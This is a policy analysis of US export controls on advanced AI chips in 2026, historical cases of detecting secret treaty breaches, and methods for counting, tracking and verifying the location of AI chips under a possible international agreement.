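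Commerce had a legal argument for doing nothing. The Bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover the rental of computing power, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. This support suggests that at least some officials wanted to close the gap.

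The government then issued its rule without the bill. The Bureau now also says that an older control already applied to some rentals. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau interprets that control as covering data centres where a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or uses more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that violated the control to report themselves. If the Bureau is right, it already had authority over the largest rentals and cannot blame the law for its failure to stop them. Otherwise, its earlier doubts were justified, and a court might narrow the new rule.

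The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of a split within the government.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

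The Bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence under its main provision if all of the following are true:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips or servers containing them.
2. The supplier knows that they are going to a particular data centre, in any country. If the data centre won't provide information about its customers, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.
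3. The data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the limit works out at 757 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them come just under the limit.

The new limit is much stricter than the older test for large customers. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the older test would have let one Chinese company rent 5,000, because that is not more than half. Earlier in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia had told data centres that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. That requirement would have allowed 4,900. Under the new rule, 758 are enough to require a licence.

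Smaller rentals are still useful, however. At 40% of their rated speed, 757 H100s could perform DeepSeek-V3's training computation in about four months. Law firms describe the limit differently. Holland & Knight refers to computing power provided to restricted "companies", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to "a" restricted company and advises data centres to track each customer group. If the limit applies separately to each company, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms without a licence. The Bureau could prevent disputes over this by publishing an example.

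The rule adds linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting one customer's work between them. It also covers a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company. It applies to chips already in place, so if a foreign data centre later starts renting out enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

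The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those online shops use, if the supplier files a report. However, Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to require operators of these systems to get a licence after 90 days, while its operative text excludes them.

A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports each transaction monthly. According to the National Law Review, the reports must include the product, quantity, TPP and final destination. These details would help investigators trace missing chips, but the exemption relies on American parents to control their foreign data centres properly.

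The Bureau will review applications under both provisions case by case, so the rule's effect will depend as much on which licences the Bureau grants as on the text. If it approved most large rentals to Chinese companies, the rule would add paperwork but prevent few of those rentals.

### Singapore, Malaysia and the Netherlands

Other governments can help a sponsor, resist it or benefit from the gaps it leaves. Singapore helped American agents inspect Megaspeed in 2025, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the blacklisting that Singapore's own investigation would continue. This cooperation did not exempt Singapore from the new licence requirement, but it may help Singaporean buyers, because the Bureau will consider how well each country enforces controls and works with American officials.

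Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 for anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips through its territory. That could stop a smuggler from forwarding servers to China, but it did not affect a data centre that kept the servers in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia could hardly have been expected to restrict these rentals, since the data centres brought investment and the United States, the sponsor of the controls, allowed the rentals too.

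The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines to China, and in 2023, after American pressure, it also required export licences for some of the company's older lithography machines. The Dutch government announced the requirement in March but applied it only from September, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. The delay may have been ordinary administration, but it also protected some of ASML's sales.

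The Bureau says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule, for example with import restrictions or stricter licensing. An analyst can later check whether the Bureau treats these countries alike. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) will be a useful comparison. Chips going there also need a licence, but Holland & Knight reports an exception for deals between approved parties. In November 2025 the government allowed the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy chips worth an estimated $1 billion, despite Meeks's concerns about their close relations with China.

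### Lobbying, bargaining and dependence

Commercial interests are an obvious explanation for the gaps. Nvidia gained from chip sales, and data centres gained from Chinese customers. *The New York Times* alleged that Lutnick tried to weaken the controls. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* summarises the *New York Times* report on a Malaysian data centre that is due to open in 2027 and expected to supply a Chinese technology company. The operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick once led and his sons now run. This is a possible conflict of interest, but it does not show that he changed a policy for the client's benefit.

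Bargaining with Beijing better explains why the administration delayed blacklisting some companies. Head Topics cites a Reuters report from June 2026 that the administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, reportedly to avoid worsening relations with China. Before adding Megaspeed, Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025. A shortage of inspectors does not explain the delay, because officials had already identified the companies.

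But the administration did take at least one measure that might annoy China. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The scandal at home may have made further delay too embarrassing, or the administration may have thought the rule less provocative than blacklisting a famous Chinese company.

Trump has also defended chip sales on strategic grounds, saying that H200 sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American firms ahead. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's software, and every Nvidia chip they buy could mean one fewer order for Huawei. If a ban would mainly speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, a looser control could serve American security better over time.

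Moolenaar disputed the evidence for this. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes his claim that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories. In his view, the older controls were working and the administration gave them up too early.

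The dependence argument also fits rentals better than sales. The United States can cut off access to a rented chip within days, but it cannot recover an H200 that has been sold and shipped to China. A sponsor whose main aim was dependence might license rentals and forbid sales. In 2026 the government approved hundreds of thousands of sales and then restricted rentals. Different departments probably wanted different things, so the result may not reflect a single strategy.

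### Applying the four tests of intent

The government knowingly and openly loosened the control on the H200. It planned to collect a fee and gave a reason that reasonable people can dispute. The secrecy about quantities deserves criticism, but the sales do not meet the definition of sabotage.

The case against Commerce is stronger for Megaspeed. Officials suspected diversion in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, and listing it would have required no new law and few staff. Nvidia could have gained from the delay, but its "no sell" decision makes it unclear how much. Two weeks after the scandal broke, Commerce used a power it had held all along. The record supports a finding of under-enforcement, but not yet one about motive. The emails, the agents' testimony and the Justice Department's request for a pause could show whether officials were protecting Nvidia or a criminal case. House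 Democrats have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the investigation.

The Bureau clearly knew about remote access too, since it had supported a bill on the subject. This gap was harder to fix than one that needed only a listing, because the agency's own advice was an obstacle. Exposure seems to have sped up the rule but was not the reason for it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, as criticism of Commerce grew, that officials were completing a long-expected measure. Legal doubt and disagreement between departments can explain most of the delay, even if no one secretly wanted the controls to fail.

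The clearest sign of a deliberate choice is that Commerce left some companies off its blacklist. If the Reuters report is accurate, officials had identified the risk and had an easy remedy, but held it back for diplomatic reasons. Whether this amounts to sabotage depends on what the administration told Congress and the public. A government can openly relax enforcement to improve relations with a rival, but it misleads people if it does so while claiming to enforce the controls fully. Public exposure has not changed the administration's blacklisting much, as all seven companies blacklisted in November were in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

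## How secret breaches of past agreements came to light

A government that secretly breaks an agreement can deny accusations, but it also has to keep its own people quiet and hide its buildings, by-products and records. In the five cases below, outsiders took between about four and 45 years to learn what was happening.

| Restriction | Breach began | What revealed it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | A Soviet scientist defected | 1989 |
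| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | about 1979 | An American satellite spotted a radar | 1983 |
| Montreal Protocol | about 2013 | Air samples contained too much of a banned gas | 2018 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | early 1980s | Inspectors searched Iraq after its defeat in war | 1991 |
| Whaling convention | 1948 | Russian scientists disclosed the true catches | 1993 |

### Insiders: Soviet biological weapons

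The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain proposed it, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final wording. They dropped a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections from the British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The United States had already ended its own biological weapons programme, so the missing inspections alone do not show which government meant to cheat.

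The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in March 1975. It had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven plants that could together begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work.

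Western governments had reason to suspect a secret Soviet weapons programme from 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had no proof until late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. He described a programme about ten times as large as Western officials had suspected. A second senior defector confirmed his account in 1992.

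The Soviet government continued to deny that it had a biological weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) dates the first joint American and British protest to 14 May 1990, although Leitenberg puts it two months earlier. That August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992, at least 17 years after the breach began. Russia's military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

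Insiders can also mislead. The FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme after 1969. Leitenberg doubts that the deception influenced Soviet decisions, but the case still shows why an analyst needs other evidence to support what a defector or spy reports. Pasechnik's account, by contrast, fitted the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he could name institutes that Western experts could then ask to visit.

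### Satellites: the Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could also help guide interceptor missiles. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times) puts it almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern border it faced.

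An American spy satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. By then the Soviet Union had been building it for about four years, and it stood ten storeys above the surrounding forest. Even a very large structure can therefore go unnoticed for years if nobody looks in the right place.

The Soviet Union could not deny that the radar existed, so it falsely claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. The satellite evidence was still strong because the radar's position and direction were themselves the breach. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that in April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to support the American charge. With a commercial photograph available, other governments no longer had to rely on American intelligence.

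In an internal memo of December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a senior official who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, had already acknowledged that the radar violated the treaty. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published the memo. Yet the Foreign Ministry's arms control expert was still denying any breach in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989 and said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. That explanation is hard to accept, since Katayev had reached the answer almost three years earlier.

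### Measurement at a distance: CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons by 2010. One of these gases, CFC-11, was widely used in insulating foam. Old foam still leaks it, but without new production the leaks should shrink every year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that emissions must have risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25%. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

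Two other measurements pointed to new emissions in the Northern Hemisphere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres grew by 50%, which the study's models could reproduce only by adding emissions. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues also considered innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for at most half of the apparent increase. Old foam would have had to leak at twice its earlier rate, which seemed improbable, and accidental production in chemical plants was probably too small. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

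Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and researchers used weather data to trace the air back to its source. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, estimated that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise in emissions, and the rest could have come from regions with too few monitoring stations.

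The measurements identified the area the emissions came from, but University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the study could not determine which industry was responsible. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. This evidence suggests non-compliance by private firms but does not show how much local officials knew.

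By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. Production seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018, so publicity may not have caused all of the drop.

### Inspection: Iraq's nuclear programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it is missing. Iraq accepted these inspections but ran a secret weapons programme for about a decade, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited.

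Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The ceasefire terms obliged it to admit inspectors with much wider powers, who found that it had come close to making a bomb.

The earlier inspections failed because they were designed to check declared sites. Baker lists several reasons experts give for this choice. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants, and they thought most countries lacked the skill to build them. They also considered wide access politically unacceptable and knew of no good way to search for hidden sites. Intelligence agencies also missed Iraq's programme, and the same type of inspection missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

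After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as asking for the designs of new facilities earlier and testing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. It also negotiated Additional Protocols, agreements under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit almost any location. Inspectors can wipe a wall with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which can detect uranium particles that remain after the equipment has gone. At three suspected sites in Iran, such samples contained man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

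The new powers help inspectors investigate a suspicious site, but inspectors still have to know where to look. Baker finds that the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have no duty to share what they know. Countries can also decline to adopt an Additional Protocol, although more than half of those without nuclear weapons have adopted one. Doubts can last even where a protocol applies. For 2021, the IAEA was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 countries with one had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

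### Late disclosure: Soviet whaling

The whaling convention of 1946 limited catches and protected some species. Each factory ship had to carry inspectors, but they came from the ship's own country. For decades, the Soviet Union sent false catch figures to the International Whaling Commission, and it did not accurately report roughly 180,000 of the whales it killed. It reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, but its fleets had killed more than 48,000.

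Signs of the Soviet cheating were visible at the time. Soviet fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks in two Antarctic seasons from 1959 to 1961, and whalers in Australia and New Zealand, who hunted the same population, soon ran out of whales. Biologists saw the collapse but lacked the catch figures to explain it. Foreign observers began sailing with the fleets in 1972, after years of delay, and the worst cheating soon ended.

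The full scale of the Soviet Union's illegal whaling emerged only after the country collapsed. In 1993 Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised Yeltsin, revealed that the official catch figures were false, and former whaling scientists produced the true records, which some of them had secretly kept. The disclosure helped biologists correct their estimates of whale populations, but it came too late to enforce the quotas.

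### How often did the strongest systems fail?

Baker's review covers three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests. He finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each kind had "zero known major failures". These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and detected all of them.

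The evidence for each is limited, for different reasons. Iran is the only known case of a country that may have pursued a nuclear weapon while an Additional Protocol applied. Under the three missile treaties with extensive inspections, there has been one allegation of serious secret cheating. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but only 26 years after the treaty took effect. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, though the timing of the accusation leaves some doubt. The worldwide sensor network for detecting nuclear tests picked up all six North Korean tests, but North Korea also announced them.

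A perfect record over a few attempts does not prove much. A system with a 50% chance of catching each violation would still catch three out of three about one time in eight.

Undiscovered cheating makes detection look more successful than it was. Suppose countries commit ten secret violations and inspectors catch five, a detection rate of 50%. If a defector later reveals one of the other five, the public record will contain five successes and one failure, and the apparent rate will be 83%. If nobody reveals any of the other five, the apparent rate will be 100%. Any count of known failures is therefore a minimum, and it depends partly on how often old secrets come out.

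Baker acknowledges this problem but gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes remain hidden. A country that wants its bomb to deter enemies or bring prestige has to reveal it, and new leaders often expose their predecessors' secrets. Of the ten countries that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them.

This reassurance would be weaker for AI. A government could use a secretly trained model to break into foreign networks or speed up weapons research without ever revealing the model. The Soviet Union also had no reason to reveal its germ weapons or its whaling, and both breaches lasted much longer than it took to discover the construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

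### Which kinds of evidence would work for AI compute?

For a secret data centre, the closest equivalent is insiders, because the site needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. But a site at the lowest proposed training limit would need only a few hundred chips, and a government could probably run it with a small, carefully chosen staff. Whistleblower protections would help most in countries where people can safely use them.

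Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the images can't establish what its chips are doing. At Krasnoyarsk, the radar's location and direction were enough to show a breach. An image of a new data centre would be enough only if the agreement required the owner to declare it and the owner had not done so.

Remote chemical measurement has no equivalent for AI chips, because a running chip gives off no distinctive substance. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists could detect it thousands of kilometres from the factories. Chips release heat, but so does every other machine that uses electricity. Wiping a building's walls can reveal uranium, but it would not reveal what the owner of an empty data centre had trained there.

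Counting chips is more promising. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium because both are rare and radioactive. Advanced chips are not radioactive, but they come from very few factories and can carry serial numbers. Declarations also help, even when they are false, because detailed claims are easier to check. Syria said it had bought the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The inconsistency was part of the evidence that Syria had been building a secret reactor.

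Inspectors at a known data centre would have a harder task than checking for a banned substance. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A limit on total FLOP avoids some of this difficulty, since inspectors would only have to measure the amount of computation. Chips do not naturally leave a trace of their activity, but Baker suggests that they could keep a tamper-evident log of it. He is cautiously optimistic, provided that engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing commercial or military secrets.

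He also recommends starting with a limited inspection system that governments can expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. However, Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that when a violator has a powerful ally, governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically.

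Evidence disclosed late would be the least useful kind. Company logs and electricity bills might eventually prove that a forbidden training run took place, if somebody kept copies, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. If a secret data centre went unnoticed for four years, as the Krasnoyarsk radar did, its owner could train at least two generations of models before anyone objected.

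## Counting AI chips to find the missing ones

Inspectors can look for hidden AI chips much as a shopkeeper looks for stolen stock. They add up what the factories made, subtract what they can find, and investigate the difference:

chips made − chips located = chips to explain

Counting AI chips can show that some are missing without anyone having to guess where a secret data centre might be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect counting to be more reliable than searching for buildings, because AI chips pass through a narrow supply chain, while new training methods let many small data centres act as one large one. But the count depends on a series of records, any of which can be wrong.

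### From the factory to the owner

The first record is factory output. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging. That leaves between 750,000 and 1.125 million chips, so the count is uncertain by 375,000 even before sales are tracked.

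Inspectors inside the packaging plants could count finished chips. They would also have to watch workers destroy the defective ones, because a factory could write off good chips as scrap and sell them. They could check the total against memory deliveries. If a chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the memory makers have delivered 600,000 stacks for it, there can't be more than 100,000 of those chips.

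Sales records make it easy to identify a chip's first buyer, but often not its last. Nvidia, which has an estimated 80–95% of the market, usually sells to partners that build servers, and these may then pass through several distributors. Grunewald and Fist blame the poor records partly on American law, which imposes criminal penalties on exporters only for wilful violations and so gives them a reason to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. In 2024, Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, which they consider far more than the region's few AI companies could need. However, chips invoiced to Singapore may have been shipped elsewhere.

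They recommend that the Bureau of Industry and Security require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which it could do under its existing powers. The monthly reports in the US rule of November 2026 are a limited version, covering only certain companies and five countries.

Customs data can reveal trade that sellers have hidden, because the exporting and importing countries should record roughly the same amount. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The direction of the gap also fits smuggling. Importers have little reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling the chips is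 legal inside China, but exporters who declare them in Malaysia risk being questioned. However, as with Jordan's oil, the two customs services may value or classify the goods differently.

Finally, owners can declare their chips. Under an agreement, each party would list its chips and their locations, and inspectors would compare the list with the sales records. The same comparison works for a single company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press figures for Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under US investigation. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

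Serial numbers let inspectors check that particular chips are present, as well as count the total. Without them, an owner could pass a count of 1,000 by borrowing chips from a neighbour. But labels are easy to copy. In written testimony to Congress, Allen cited a press investigation which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. A number that inspectors read electronically from the chip itself would be harder to fake.

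### What 4.5 million unexplained chips can prove

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to work through the subtraction for the whole world. The figures are in H100-equivalents.

| | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the world | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, both small companies and unknown ones | 3.36 million | 17% |

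The last two rows make up the 4.5 million that Epoch could not trace to a particular company. Part of this remainder belongs to smaller companies that operate openly, so it is not all hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which makes hidden facilities possible but does not show that any exist.

The 1.12 million chips attributed to China probably exclude most smuggled ones. Epoch's figures imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which is close to that total. Smuggled chips are therefore more likely to be among the 3.36 million, or still attributed to a company that has secretly resold them.

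That second possibility also casts some doubt on the 15.7 million. We can know which company bought a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch's public catalogue of data centres, which deliberately includes only large sites, covers only 15% of the world's AI chips, or about 3 million. Governments could locate many more if owners had to declare every location.

Bookkeeping errors can also make chips appear to be missing. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had added around 1 million H100-equivalents to that category and to the world total. That is equal to almost 30% of the 3.36 million in the table. Under a treaty, an error like this might lead one government to accuse another of hiding chips that don't exist.

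Even a 1% error in a count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is 202,000, while a few hundred H100s would be enough to violate the proposed training ban with the lowest threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes that ban, says that bringing most chips under monitoring is feasible but that ruling out a secret project with undeclared chips would be a significant challenge.

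### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two smuggling routes by multiplying quantities such as the number of sellers and the chips each one sold in a year. Most of the inputs came from press investigations, so they extrapolated from reported cases to unreported ones.

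They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If every seller had that much, the total would be:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Some of the listings were probably fake, and the biggest deals are unlikely to appear online, so an estimate based on the listings could be too high or too low. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that a determined smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median is 11 times as high, which suggests that these estimates depend heavily on what journalists happen to uncover.

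Epoch AI's later estimate covers smuggling up to the end of 2025 and uses two methods. The first counts chips that left legitimate supply chains. Allegations in indictments and press reports add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, because many were Nvidia's faster B200. Two cases account for almost 90% of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other involves Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the servers in China, but it suggests that most of the rest went there too.

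Epoch then has to guess how much smuggling went undetected. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the total is 187,500, but if they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch assumes a detection rate roughly within this range, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because investigators who catch a regular smuggler can also uncover earlier shipments. This side of the estimate gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

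The other side of the estimate counts chips resold inside China. Epoch assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures together and then the high ones gives a range from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. Epoch then adds chips that buyers obtained without going through these sellers, and estimates a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

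Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Combining the two estimates narrows the range, but this is justified only if their errors are mostly independent. Several smugglers appear in the data for both, and both depend on what reporters and prosecutors chose to investigate, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The table compares the published estimates, using Epoch's figures for each. ChinaTalk is a newsletter about China. The ranges are 90% intervals.

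| | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | uses Grunewald and Fist | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from the CNAS paper. Malaysian trade data provide a more independent check. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is plausible for one route among several. Demand can provide another check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute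 Does China Have?* pairs its count of China's chip supply with an estimate of how much compute the country uses.

Smuggling on this scale has clearly weakened the US controls, but the range is too wide to say by how much. Smuggled chips are a useful supplement to China's legal supply at the low end of the range and most of what China has at the high end. A government could support very different policies by quoting only one end, so an analyst should ask which detection rate any official figure is based on. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

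### Visiting, tracking and questioning the chips

The Bureau relies on a few overseas officers for end-use checks. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that it had six for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit the Bureau's investigations inside China.

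An inspection can fail even when it takes place. In one case, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a data centre where Nvidia's staff could see the chips. After some weeks, the chips were moved to China. The inspection could establish only where the chips were that day, so the buyer just had to keep them there until the inspectors left.

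Later unannounced visits would make this harder. Inspectors would not have to examine every machine, because random checks are good at catching large diversions, though they often miss small ones. The 2,400 chips would fill 300 servers holding eight each. If 30 servers were missing, an inspector who picked 20 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asked to see those machines would have an 89% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. If only three were missing, the chance would be 19%.

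Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation that prosecutors announced in December 2025, concerned deception that began before the chips left the country. The Department of Justice alleged that smugglers bought chips through front buyers, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and described the goods as ordinary computer parts. An official who compared the boxes with their papers would have found that they matched. One defendant also allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled goods and told them not to mention China. Epoch's records for Hao Global, a Texas company in the case, list 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China.

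Hidden trackers work even when the papers are false, because they follow the goods. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly placed them in some server shipments the officials considered at high risk of diversion. A tracker can reveal a warehouse or a middleman that investigators didn't know about, but it stops being useful when its battery dies or a smuggler finds it. Officials can only put trackers in shipments they already suspect, so the method helps build cases but doesn't produce a count of missing chips.

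#### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification would let a chip provide evidence of its own position. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets a maximum distance:

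maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. Its owner can add delay to make it seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Timing its replies to several servers narrows down its location further.

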